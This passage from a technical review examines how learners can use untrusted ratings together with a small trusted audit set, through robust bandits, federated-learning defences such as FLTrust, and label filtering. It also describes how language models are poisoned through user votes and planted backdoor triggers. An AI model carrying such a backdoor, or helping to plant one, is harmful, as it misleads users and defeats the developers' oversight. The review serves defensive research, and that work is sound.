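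Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order K × min(C, T√(K/B)), plus a term like the regret without an attack. The proof also adds at most one unit of regret per audit, a term missing from the theorem's statement. In the running example, the guarantee beats the audit-only rate of 22,000 when 5C is below 22,000, which requires the attacker's total corruption C to be less than about 4,500, or 0.45% of the largest possible total. Under a heavier attack, the guarantee is up to K times worse than the guarantee from ignoring the users.

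These comparisons show only how the bounds scale. With the actual constants, even when nobody attacks, the bound for a million rounds is far above a million, which is the most any learner can lose at one unit per round.

The guarantee also assumes a weak attacker, who must decide what to corrupt before seeing which action the learner chooses. Chatbot users read an answer before they rate it, so they are strong attackers in this sense. Rangi and colleagues sketch a variant for strong attackers, but it requires C to be known in advance. They leave open whether an efficient method exists when C is unknown.

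### When ratings beat audits alone

Other methods make assumptions about the users' bias instead of the amount of corruption. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) describes a learner that starts with a large set of old data whose averages may be wrong. The old data could be user ratings, and the new data audited rewards. For each action, the algorithm computes one upper confidence bound from the new data alone and another from all the data, allowing for a bias of up to V in the old data. It then uses the lower bound of the two. This beats ignoring the old data if V is a valid and reasonably small limit on the bias. Without such a limit, no method can reliably do better than ignoring the old data, and a V that guarantees an improvement cannot be determined from the new data.

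The bias matters less if the learner sees both a surrogate reward and the true reward in the same rounds. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, adapted the correction from prediction-powered inference to bandits. When the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, their regret bound is never worse than the best achievable without surrogate rewards. It is strictly better if the two rewards are correlated for at least one suboptimal action, however biased the surrogate rewards are. But the learner receives a true reward in every round, so the method reduces bad choices without reducing the share of rounds that need an audit. It also assumes a stable relationship between the two rewards, which attackers could change.

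In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the learner decides which rounds to audit. A company wants to find the best of several customer-service setups. A language model scores each conversation for about $0.01, and a human expert can review it for about $0.20. In each round, the algorithm tests the current leader and its strongest challenger. Once it has the model's score, it sets the probability π of an audit, which is higher where earlier audits found larger discrepancies. Dividing each measured discrepancy by π keeps the correction unbiased, as with any uneven audit sample.

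In a test on support tickets, the method chose the best setup in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by about 90%. In simulations, concentrating audits on unreliable scores cut the total cost by about half compared with auditing at a uniform rate. Late audits do not invalidate the method, but they can delay the decision by up to the longest wait for an audit.

The proven bound, which Ao and colleagues acknowledge is conservative, is much less favorable than these results. It contains a factor of ¼ + 1/π_min², where π_min is the lowest audit probability the algorithm may use. With a constant audit rate of 10% and the prices above, the bound on cost is about 11 times as high as with an audit in every round. The experiment shows that cheap feedback can make most audits unnecessary when it comes from a language model that is not trying to deceive anyone.

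### One trust score per rater

None of these methods keeps track of who sent each rating. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting in which the same raters score every action, and gave each rater a weight. After each audit, the algorithm multiplies a rater's weight by

e^(−η × |rating − audited value|)

where η sets the speed of learning. If biased raters are on average further from the audits than honest ones by a margin γ, their combined weight relative to the honest raters' falls by a factor of e^(−ηγ) per audit. Suppose liars outnumber honest raters four to one, η is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. After 100 audits, the liars' total weight is about 0.0002 times that of the honest raters. In simulations where 80% of the raters were biased, the method recovered good behaviour in a grid world, a simulated hopping robot and a bandit with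 ten actions.

The audits work only if they cover something that the dishonest raters lie about. In the grid world, most raters gave +10 to a worthless "candy" square. The audits covered only lava, but they exposed these raters, who also scored a step into lava at −1 instead of −50. If the raters had lied only about candy, they would have kept their weights.

### Raters who are honest only in some contexts

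Ghasemi and Crowley's *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) makes trust in such raters depend on context. For example, a rater might be reliable on arithmetic but, on politics, side with whatever the person asking already believes. In each round, the learner receives a context x, a list of d numbers that describes the request, and chooses one of K actions. All M raters then score that action. A rater's score is the true reward plus random noise and a bias that can depend on the context and the action. With probability p, an audit reveals whether the action was good.

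The algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, does the following in each round:

1. It gives each rater m a trust score w_m = σ(θ_m · x), which lies between 0 and 1. The list of coefficients θ_m belongs to that rater.
2. It predicts the reward of each action as a linear function of the context, adds a bonus for uncertainty as UCB does, and chooses the action with the highest total.
3. It collects the ratings. If there is an audit, it adjusts θ_m to raise the trust score in similar contexts for each rater who agreed with the audit, and to lower it for each rater who did not.
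4. It updates its reward predictions, counting each rating in proportion to the rater's trust score.

The audits affect only the trust scores. The reward predictions come entirely from the ratings.

Trusting a biased rater does more harm than distrusting an honest one, which is a reason to require strong evidence before trusting a rater. If the algorithm keeps trusting a biased rater, the bias enters its predictions and does not shrink with more data, so it can incur extra loss in every round. Distrusting honest raters only leaves the algorithm with less data. When it keeps a share q of the honest ratings, the regret from random noise grows by a factor of √(1/q), so discarding three quarters of them doubles that part of the regret.

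Ignoring constants and logarithms, Ghasemi and Crowley give the regret as at most

√(T × V / p) + d√T + εT

V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complicated the boundary between a rater's honest and dishonest contexts can be. It is d + 1 for a flat boundary. The tolerance ε is the largest bias that still counts as trustworthy.

The first term comes from learning which raters to trust. After t rounds there have been about pt audits, and the chance of misjudging a rater in a new context is of order √(V/(pt)). Summing this over T rounds gives a term of order √(TV/p), so halving it takes four times as many audits. The second term is the standard one for learning a linear function. The third grows in proportion to T because small biases in trusted ratings never average out.

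The dependence on 1/√p follows from the same argument about gaps as the result for fixed budgets. Detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² audits, and therefore 1/(pΔ²) rounds. Each of those rounds can add Δ to the loss, for a total of 1/(pΔ). If Δ is about 1/√(pT), detection takes the whole run and the loss is about √(T/p).

However, the proof of the upper bound has a gap. It counts at most one unit of regret for each round in which the algorithm wrongly trusts someone, and assumes the learner had only good data in the remaining rounds. But CESA-LinUCB never removes or reweights old ratings, so a biased rating it once trusted continues to distort later predictions. The bound may hold for a modified algorithm, but the printed proof does not establish it for CESA-LinUCB.

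### The lower bound and its repair

Ghasemi and Crowley also aim to prove that every learner without audits fails when honest raters are in the minority. They describe two cases that are supposed to produce identical ratings even though different actions are best. As printed, however, the construction has the liars report the same thing in both cases, which makes the cases easy to tell apart.

If two of ten raters are honest and the other eight are liars who always favor action B, the raters split two to eight when action A is better and all favor B when B is better. A learner that knows this setup can identify the better action just by checking whether anyone disagrees.

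The symmetric two-worlds argument fixes the proof. In each world, the liars imitate the honest raters of the other, so the ratings are identical in both. The argument still shows that audits are necessary, but it requires the liars' behaviour to depend on the truth.

### What the simulation tests

The simulation of CESA-LinUCB used 20-dimensional contexts, five actions and ten raters. Two raters were honest. Three were honest in half of the contexts and reversed the rewards in the other half. The remaining five rated everything at about 1.0.

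CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100. Learners that used the mean or median rating kept accumulating regret at a steady rate, and the median did worse than the mean. The honest raters ended up with most of the trust, while the partly honest raters received an intermediate amount that rose and fell with the context, as intended.

Calling these raters 80% adversarial makes the task sound harder than it was. In half of the contexts, five of the ten raters were telling the truth. The five who praised everything raised every action's average rating equally, so they did not change which action looked best, and a developer could spot them without any audits.

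Performance was poor with audit rates below about 1%, improved steeply up to about 5% and then levelled off. This roughly agrees with the bound, in which the first term falls to the size of the second when p = V/d², which here is 21/400, or about 5%. But V and d vary between problems, so 5% is not a general recommendation for how much feedback to audit.

The most informative comparison would be with a learner that uses the audits and ignores the raters. Ghasemi and Crowley list this baseline among their methods, but neither the text nor the figure captions report its result. A rough calculation suggests that the bound alone cannot show whether CESA-LinUCB does better than this baseline. An audit-only learner has to estimate d coefficients for each of K actions, so by analogy with T√(K/B) its regret should be of order √(KdT/p). With the simulation's dimensions, an audit rate of 5% and a million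 rounds, this is about 45,000, while the first two terms of the bound for CESA-LinUCB add up to about 40,000.

User feedback should help more when the number of actions, K, is large, because learning whom to trust does not get harder as K grows. Feedback probably also helped in the shorter simulations, where auditing 5% of 5,000 rounds provides only about 250 yes-or-no answers for estimating 100 coefficients. Without the missing result, though, we can't tell how much of the success came from the ratings.

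### Drift, adaptive raters and faulty audits

All of these guarantees assume that the averages stay fixed. An explore-then-commit learner keeps its choice even if another action becomes better. If each weekly retraining could change which action is best, the developer in the running example would need 5,500 audits every week instead of once. CESA-LinUCB has a similar problem when raters' reliability changes over time, a case that Ghasemi and Crowley leave out of their analysis.

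Their simulation also used raters with fixed strategies. In the earlier paper on one trust score per rater, liars can adjust their bias to keep their influence. If σ is the average error of an audit, a rater whose average bias exceeds 2σ does worse on the audits than an honest rater and loses influence exponentially fast. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that liars must become nearly truthful to keep their influence, and in their simulation the liars' bias fell almost to zero. But the theorem doesn't rule out a bias of up to 2σ. If most raters share such a bias, it can reverse the ranking of two actions that are close in quality.

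A limit on average bias also does little against raters who behave honestly at first and lie later. Suppose four fifths of the raters are honest until every rater has the same weight, and then that four fifths starts to lie. With η = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, it takes 14 audits before the remaining honest raters have more total weight than the liars. That is about 280 rounds at an audit rate of 5%, and about 14,000 at 0.1%.

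Finally, the audits themselves can be wrong. More audits can make up for random errors. If 10% of yes-or-no audits give the wrong answer at random, the measured gaps between actions shrink to 80% of their true size, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many audits. But if the overseer consistently overrates an action by more than the gap between it and the best action, further audits only make the learner more confident in the wrong choice. CESA-LinUCB needs audits that identify trustworthy raters more often than chance, and its analysis assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the audits.

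## Experiments with classifiers: a small clean dataset against corrupted contributors

Classifiers are convenient for testing these ideas because the experimenter knows the right label for every example, can corrupt as much of the data as they like, and can measure the damage exactly. Many of the experiments come from *federated learning*, a way of training one model on data that stays on many people's devices. Google uses it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to the contributors. Each contributor trains it a little further on their own data and sends back an *update*, the list of changes to the model's parameters. The server then combines the updates into one and applies it to the model.

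Servers usually average the updates they receive, giving more weight to contributors with more data. With this method, a single contributor can move the model anywhere by sending a large enough update. Researchers call contributors *Byzantine* if they may send anything, including updates they have coordinated with others. If the server holds a small clean dataset, that dataset is the trusted signal and the updates are the untrusted feedback.

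### Rules that use no trusted data

Suppose f of the n contributors are malicious. Three well-known rules try to limit their influence by comparing the updates with one another:

- *Krum* adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the one update with the smallest total.
- The *coordinate median* takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The *trimmed mean* discards the k highest and k lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where k must be at least f.

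Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, and the other two require 2f + 1 < n. With 100 contributors, Krum can tolerate at most 48 malicious ones and the others at most 49. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences and found that 16 need an honest majority or something stricter, as the two-worlds argument would suggest. The exception is FLTrust, which relies on a clean dataset.

An honest majority of contributors is often not enough to protect the model. Honest contributors hold different data, so their updates vary, and attackers can keep their own updates within that normal variation while pushing the model in the same direction every round. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested Krum on handwritten digits against an attack designed for it. With only a tenth of the contributors malicious, Krum's error rate rose to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten digits.

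### How FLTrust works

FLTrust uses the clean dataset to decide which direction an update should point in and how long it may be. In each round:

1. The server trains the current model on its clean data, exactly as a contributor would, and obtains its own update g₀.
2. It computes the cosine of the angle between g₀ and each contributor's update g_i. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
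3. It sets negative cosines to zero. The result is the contributor's trust score, s_i.
4. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by the trust scores.

In symbols, the combined update is

g = (1 / Σ s_j) × Σ s_i × (|g₀| / |g_i|) × g_i

Take a model with two parameters, a server update of (2, 0) and three contributors:

| Contributor | Update | Length | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
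|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 (honest) | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| 3 (malicious) | (−100, 0) | 100 | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) |

The plain average of the three updates is (−31, 0.33), which moves the model backwards. FLTrust excludes the third contributor's update and produces (1.43, 0). The second value is 0 because the two honest updates' errors in that parameter cancel.

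An attacker who knows the rule would choose a less obvious direction. If the third contributor sends an update pointing along (1, 1), its trust score is 0.71 and the combined update becomes (1.42, 0.47). The model still moves forward, but it also drifts sideways. Every update with a positive trust score points at least partly the same way as g₀, so attackers can turn the combined update away from the server's direction but can't reverse it, however many of them there are.

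Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how far the final model can be from the best one, however many contributors are malicious. For a model with d parameters and k clean examples, the limit grows with √(d/k). In the digit experiments, d was more than 100,000 and k was 100. The rate is the same as for the trusted-only baseline and does not depend on the number of contributors, so the theorem cannot show that using their updates helps. The theorem also assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. The case for FLTrust therefore depends on its test results.

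### Error rates under attack

Cao and colleagues used six datasets: two versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), microscope images of tissue from cancer patients (CH-MNIST) and smartphone sensor readings of people walking, sitting or lying down. In most tests there were 100 contributors, of whom 20 were malicious. The clean set had 100 examples, except in one test on digits, where enlarging it to as many as 500 lowered the error rates only slightly. The table gives each rule's highest error rate across four attacks meant to ruin the model as a whole. One was an adaptive attack that Cao and colleagues optimised against FLTrust with full knowledge of everyone's data.

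| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread evenly | 4% | 16% | 90% | 13% | 13% | 4% |
| Digits, spread unevenly | 4% | 28% | 91% | 23% | 90% | 6% |
| Clothing | 10% | 90% | 90% | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| Photographs | 16% | 90% | 90% | 72% | 82% | 20% |
| Phone sensors | 3% | 32% | 22% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| Tissue | 10% | 64% | 95% | 55% | 47% | 13% |

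Without an attack, FLTrust was never more than 4 points worse than plain averaging. In a *backdoor* attack, malicious contributors teach the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. This attack succeeded on at most 3% of such inputs under FLTrust and on up to 100% under plain averaging. Under the adaptive attack, the share of malicious contributors that FLTrust could withstand without losing accuracy ranged from 40% to 60% or more, depending on the dataset.

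Cao and colleagues report the trusted-only baseline for only one dataset, the unevenly spread digits. A model trained on the 100 clean images alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust without an attack and 6% under the worst attack. Adding the untrusted contributors therefore improved on the trusted data alone, even when a fifth of them were attacking. A model trained on 100 photographs would probably do even worse, but the phone sensor task is simpler, so it is hard to guess how much the contributors added there.

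The clean data helped most when the server used it only as a reference. When the server also included its own update in the average, with a trust score of 1, the error rate on the same digits was 7% without an attack but 94% under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues suggest that a small clean set, given so much weight, outweighs the honest contributors. That explains a slight loss of accuracy better than a collapse. Setting negative cosines to zero and rescaling were also necessary. Without the zeroing, the error rate was at least 90% under every attack, and without rescaling, the backdoor attack raised it to 94%.

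### A clean set from the wrong distribution

An overseer's judgments may cover some topics far more thoroughly than others. To imitate this, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the clean set from a single class, such as one digit. A representative clean set would have 10% to 17% of its examples in that class. The table shows error rates under the adaptive attack, and in the last column, for comparison, without any attack:

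| Dataset | Representative | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 60%, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread evenly | 4% | 8% | 12% | 90% | 5% |
| Digits, spread unevenly | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 8% |
| Clothing | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| Photographs | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 21% |
| Phone sensors | 5% | 6% | 9% | 48% | 6% |
| Tissue | 13% | 14% | 89% | 89% | 13% |

FLTrust works well with a moderate imbalance but fails abruptly when the imbalance is larger. At 60%, the models for clothing, photographs and tissue were almost useless under attack, but without an attack they performed nearly as well as they had at lower levels. A developer who tested the system only with honest contributors would therefore miss the problem.

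### What later work found

FLTrust has held up better than most defences of its age. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) studied attackers who never communicate with each other, as might happen if malware infected many phones. With 20% of contributors malicious, their attack reduced accuracy by as much as 81 percentage points under some defences. Under FLTrust, accuracy fell by less than 9 points, and no attack in the comparison reduced it by more than about 12. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. This objection matters little for chatbots, because their developers collect trusted judgments anyway.

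*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Three of ten contributors flipped labels to make the model confuse one class with another. The attack succeeded 12.6% of the time with plain averaging and 0.8% with FLTrust. But FLTrust gave every contributor a positive trust score in every round, so it reduced the attackers' influence but never excluded anyone. In a run where half the contributors were malicious, the attack's success rate rose from 3.0% to 4.0% between rounds 40 and 50. The increase is small, but a company that retrains its model indefinitely would want to know whether the rate keeps rising.

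*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that many tested them under easy conditions. About 30% used only MNIST, which is so easy that a model may survive an attack without any defence. About 40% relied on crude attacks, and half gave every contributor the same mix of data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. Only 4% looked at how well the model served individual contributors. Cao and colleagues avoided the worst of these shortcuts, but all their contributors took part in every round, which is unrealistic for millions of phones.

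Small simulations can also exaggerate the danger. Only 24% of the papers considered systems with a great many devices, a few of which take part in each round. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 50 users per round. Their attack had no effect, even on plain averaging. An attacker with a realistic budget controls only a tiny share of the contributors in a system of that size.

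### Choosing updates by their loss

A server with clean data can also test each contributor's model directly. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server measures the loss of every submitted model on the clean data, divides the losses into a low and a high group with a standard clustering method, and averages only the models in the low group. The server doesn't need to know how many contributors are malicious, and in principle it needs only one honest contributor besides itself.

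The argument for this is simplest if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the clean data. Suppose this loss is always within δ of the true loss. Whatever the attackers send, the chosen model does at least as well on the clean data as any honest contributor's model. Its true loss is therefore at most 2δ above the average true loss of the honest models. More clean data makes δ smaller.

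This argument does not cover the version that Kritharakis and colleagues tested, which averages a whole group. Five of their ten contributors were malicious, so nobody has tested the more striking claim that one honest contributor is enough. On CIFAR-10, the new method's accuracy was 67% without an attack and about 65% under each of three simple attacks, while plain averaging fell to 32% or lower. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, did equally well on CIFAR-10. But with flipped labels on MNIST, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 98% for the new method. Multi-Krum isn't designed for cases where half the contributors are malicious.

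Kritharakis and colleagues do not compare their method with FLTrust or the trusted-only baseline. The second omission matters a great deal because the server had nearly as many clean images as each contributor had. It took them from the standard test sets and, after setting aside the part used for measuring accuracy, had about 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for MNIST. A model trained on 4,000 clean digits would already be quite accurate. The method can also miss a model with a backdoor, which can do perfectly well on clean data and would then land in the low-loss group.

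All contributors in these tests had the same mix of data. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, 2025) adapts the idea to contributors whose data differ. It ranks the models by loss and adds them greedily, starting with the best. This method beat Krum, the median and the trimmed mean in most scenarios tested.

### When working alone is better

In all these methods, the server decides how to treat the contributors. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, ask how far a participant who trusts only their own data should cooperate with a group that includes attackers. The participant minimises

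(1 − w) × (loss on own data) + w × (average loss of the honest participants)

The participant cannot compute the group's part exactly and instead estimates it with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. At w = 0 the participant works alone, which is the trusted-only baseline, and at w = 1 it collaborates fully.

When the goal is to estimate an average, and the group is large, the best weight according to their error bound is

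w = V / ((1 + κ)V + D² + κS²)

V is the variance of the participant's own estimate, D is the distance between the participant's true average and the honest group's, and S² measures how much the honest participants differ. κ measures the damage attackers can do, and is about f/(n − 2f) for the rule they used. The formula resembles the optimal weight for users with a known contamination rate, but here the attackers' influence depends on how much the honest participants disagree.

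In one simulation, 100 of the 600 participants were attackers, and each participant had 20 data points with a standard deviation of 15. The true averages of the honest participants varied with a standard deviation of 2. This makes V = 11.25, κ = 0.25, and D² and S² about 4 each, so w is 0.59. Without attackers, w would be 0.74. With 2,000 data points instead of 20, w would be only 0.02, and the participant could almost ignore the group. Even with 150 attackers, the right amount of collaboration halved the error compared with working alone.

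For classifiers, the best weight can be exactly zero. Up to constants, it is

w = (√(P/m) − M) / ((f/n) × G²)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. P is the complexity of the classifier, m is the number of examples the participant has, M is the mismatch between the participant's data and the group's, and G² measures the disagreement among the honest participants' gradients. If M is larger than √(P/m), the threshold from the theory of learning from different domains, working alone is better even without attackers. Below the threshold, attackers reduce the useful amount of collaboration in proportion to their number.

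Allouah and colleagues tested this with 20 participants on MNIST and on a dataset of phishing websites. With nine attackers, full collaboration gave an accuracy below 50%, and working alone was much better. With three or six attackers and little data per participant, a weight w strictly between 0 and 1 was often best. This is the only federated experiment here that includes the trusted-only baseline in every comparison. However, Allouah and colleagues picked the best w after seeing the results. A real participant would have to choose it in advance or use some trusted data to find it.

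### From images to user reactions

People agree on which digit a picture shows, so honest contributors in these experiments have correct labels. But sincere users of a chatbot can share a bias, and a rule like FLTrust may fail to filter it out. In a model with three parameters, for accuracy, clarity and flattery, the overseer's update might be (1, 1, −1), which means more accuracy, more clarity and less flattery, while every user's update is (1, 1, 1). The cosine between the two is 1/3, so all users get a positive trust score, and the combined update is (1, 1, 1). The model becomes more flattering, against the overseer's judgment, because the users' agreement with the overseer on accuracy and clarity keeps the cosine positive.

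Contributors also send far more information than users do. In the digit experiments, each contributor trained on about 600 labelled images, which gives its update a fairly clear direction. A single thumbs-up produces an update that is mostly noise, so the sign of its cosine with the server's update may be close to random. A developer could pool each user's reactions over time, but many users leave only one or two.

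The benchmarks also make the trusted-only baseline look weak, because a network that starts from random parameters learns little from 100 images. A chatbot has already learned a lot before it receives feedback, so a few hundred careful judgments may improve it much more, leaving less for users to add. Finally, the images stay the same throughout training, whereas each new version of a chatbot changes what its users see and react to.

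### Correcting labels with trusted examples

A developer who collects feedback sees the individual labels and can try to correct them directly. Two methods from 2018 did this with a small set of trusted examples. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, introduced *gold loss correction*, which estimates how labels go wrong:

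1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, errors included.
2. Run it on the trusted examples. For each true class, average its predictions to estimate how often people give each label to members of that class.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the true class. Before comparing its predictions with the untrusted labels, convert them into predictions of what people would say, using the estimates from step 2.

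Suppose users label 40% of unsafe messages as safe and 10% of safe messages as unsafe. If the new classifier gives a message a 90% chance of being unsafe, the predicted chance that a user labels it unsafe is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. Ordinary training would make the classifier output 55%, but with the correction it can output 90% and still match the users' labels.

This correction works even if most labels are wrong, as long as the errors follow a consistent pattern. But it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. An attacker who mislabels messages about one obscure topic would hardly change the estimated error rates, and the correction would leave those labels uncorrected.

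*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, by Ren, Zeng and colleagues, makes no assumption about the pattern of errors. At each training step, the method checks whether learning from an example would also reduce the loss on the trusted set, which depends roughly on whether the example's gradient points in a similar direction to the trusted set's. Examples that would increase the trusted loss get a weight of zero, and the others are weighted in proportion to how much they would reduce it. FLTrust later applied much the same test to whole contributors. Meta-Weight-Net, a 2019 successor, trains a small network to set the weights. Neither of the 2018 methods tracks who supplied a label, so someone who has given 50 bad labels is treated the same as anyone else.

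### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether it helps to keep track. Their task is closer to user feedback than recognising digits. People send messages and label them safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Each training set had 200 messages from users who contributed about ten each. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls of one of these types:

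- Ordinary trolls flip 80% of their labels.
- Master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to classify, such as insults without swear words.
- Lazy trolls label most messages at random.
- Safe trolls call everything safe, and unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and call them all safe.

To find bad labels, Ju and colleagues trained classifiers on part of the data and compared their predictions with the users' labels on the rest. They then removed the messages where the two disagreed, the users with too many disagreements, or both. They also measured the ceiling, the error rate after removing exactly the bad labels, which is possible only because the experimenters know which ones they are. In the table, safe and unsafe messages count equally towards the error rate, so guessing would give 50%:

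| Trolls | No filtering | Messages removed | Users removed | Both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering out whole users removed too much on its own, because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Combining it with a filter on individual messages worked much better. A user's record helps to expose a troll, and the message filter then catches bad labels from users who look acceptable overall. When there were no trolls, filtering lowered performance by only a point or two.

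Every filter raised the error rate against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of these trolls' messages to learn from. Removing users gave the highest error rate, 38%, even though everything it removed came from trolls. Ju and colleagues do not explain this.

None of the filters uses trusted data, and even the small validation set used to tune them contained trolls' labels. There is no trusted-only baseline, but the ceiling gives a rough estimate of one. Perfect removal leaves about 120 correctly labelled messages with ordinary trolls and about 100 with gaslight trolls, so an overseer who supplied that many labels could expect an error rate of about 5% to 8%. The filters never did better than 8% on data with trolls, so in this experiment 200 labels from a crowd that was half trolls were no more useful than about 100 trusted ones.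 Many thousands of user labels could still do better, but Ju and colleagues did not test this.

Ju and colleagues tested the idea on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released to the public. Crowdworkers had judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 newly labelled messages from 81 conversations, a score that also used the person's other messages identified bad ones more accurately than a score based on each message alone. They tested only detection and did not train a chatbot on the filtered conversations. They also leave open whether errors would build up or correct themselves if a model learned from its users over many rounds.

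## Experiments with language models trained on user feedback

Because a language model has many skills, false feedback can change what it does on one subject while its general test scores stay the same. This makes the damage harder for developers to notice than when bad labels raise a classifier's error rate. A single user may be able to cause such damage to a language model.

### A few hundred votes from one account

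*LLM Hypnosis* tested its single-account attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. The experimenters trained it on a mixture of the attacker's votes and votes on ordinary conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single thumbs up or down instead of pairs. For one vote, the loss is

1 − σ(β × f × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and β is a constant. The log-ratio r compares the reply's probability under the current model with its probability under a frozen copy, and z measures how far the model has drifted from that copy overall. A thumbs-up raises the reply's probability and a thumbs-down lowers it, and votes on unrelated replies do little to offset either change.

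In the first test, the attacker cast 200 of the 2,000 votes, trying to teach the model that an invented animal was real. Before training, the model gave the false statement a higher probability than an ordinary answer on 5% of the test questions. After training, that share rose to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. It reached 97% when the attacker could also write the replies.

The second test used false financial headlines, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day. The experimenters trained 240 models for each mix of votes. These are the shares of questions on which the models preferred the false headline:

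| Ordinary votes | No false votes | 1,000 false votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Using five times as many ordinary votes diluted the attack a little, reducing its effect from 58 points to 41. The model's general knowledge score stayed near 60% throughout. Making the model prefer insecure code took more effort, with 2,000 false votes out of 5,000 raising its preference for such code from at most 3% to 53%.

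The tests measured which of two statements the model assigned a higher probability, not how often it would generate the false one unprompted. They covered one model, two invented facts, four headlines and one coding flaw. Even in the most diluted mix, 1,000 false votes made up 9% of the total, a far larger share than one account could contribute to a popular chatbot's feedback. The ordinary votes also came from a dataset the model had already been trained on, and were about other subjects. Nobody measured how many honest votes about the same headline would cancel the false ones. The version of *LLM Hypnosis* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds that the effect persists under direct preference optimization (DPO).

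The experiment had no overseer, but a developer who ignored the votes would have kept the original model, which was more accurate on every subject the attacker chose.

### The share of bad data and the number of bad examples

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies more powerful attackers, who can edit some of the preference pairs. One attack tries to plant a backdoor, so that the model mentions a brand or a political subject whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Fu and colleagues edited 3% of the pairs and tested 21 open models. When the prompt contained the phrase, the share of replies that mentioned the target rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable.

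Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 78 points at 14 billion, but in the Yi-1.5 family it fell from 2.3 points to 0.7 as the models got bigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of edited pairs from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the frequency F with which the model named the target:

log F = a × (share of edited pairs) + constant

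For the model Llama-3-8b and the brand Tesla, a is 143 and the constant is −7.4, so each additional percentage point of edited pairs multiplies the frequency of mentions by about four. The fitted frequency is 0.06% with no edited pairs, about 4% when the share is 3%, and almost 80% when it is 5%. Under Fu and colleagues' formula, editing 0.1% of the pairs would raise the frequency by only 15%, from 0.06% to 0.07%, which seems to conflict with their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model.

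That experiment used a dataset of fixed size, so the share and the number of bad examples rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

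Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 succeeded at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

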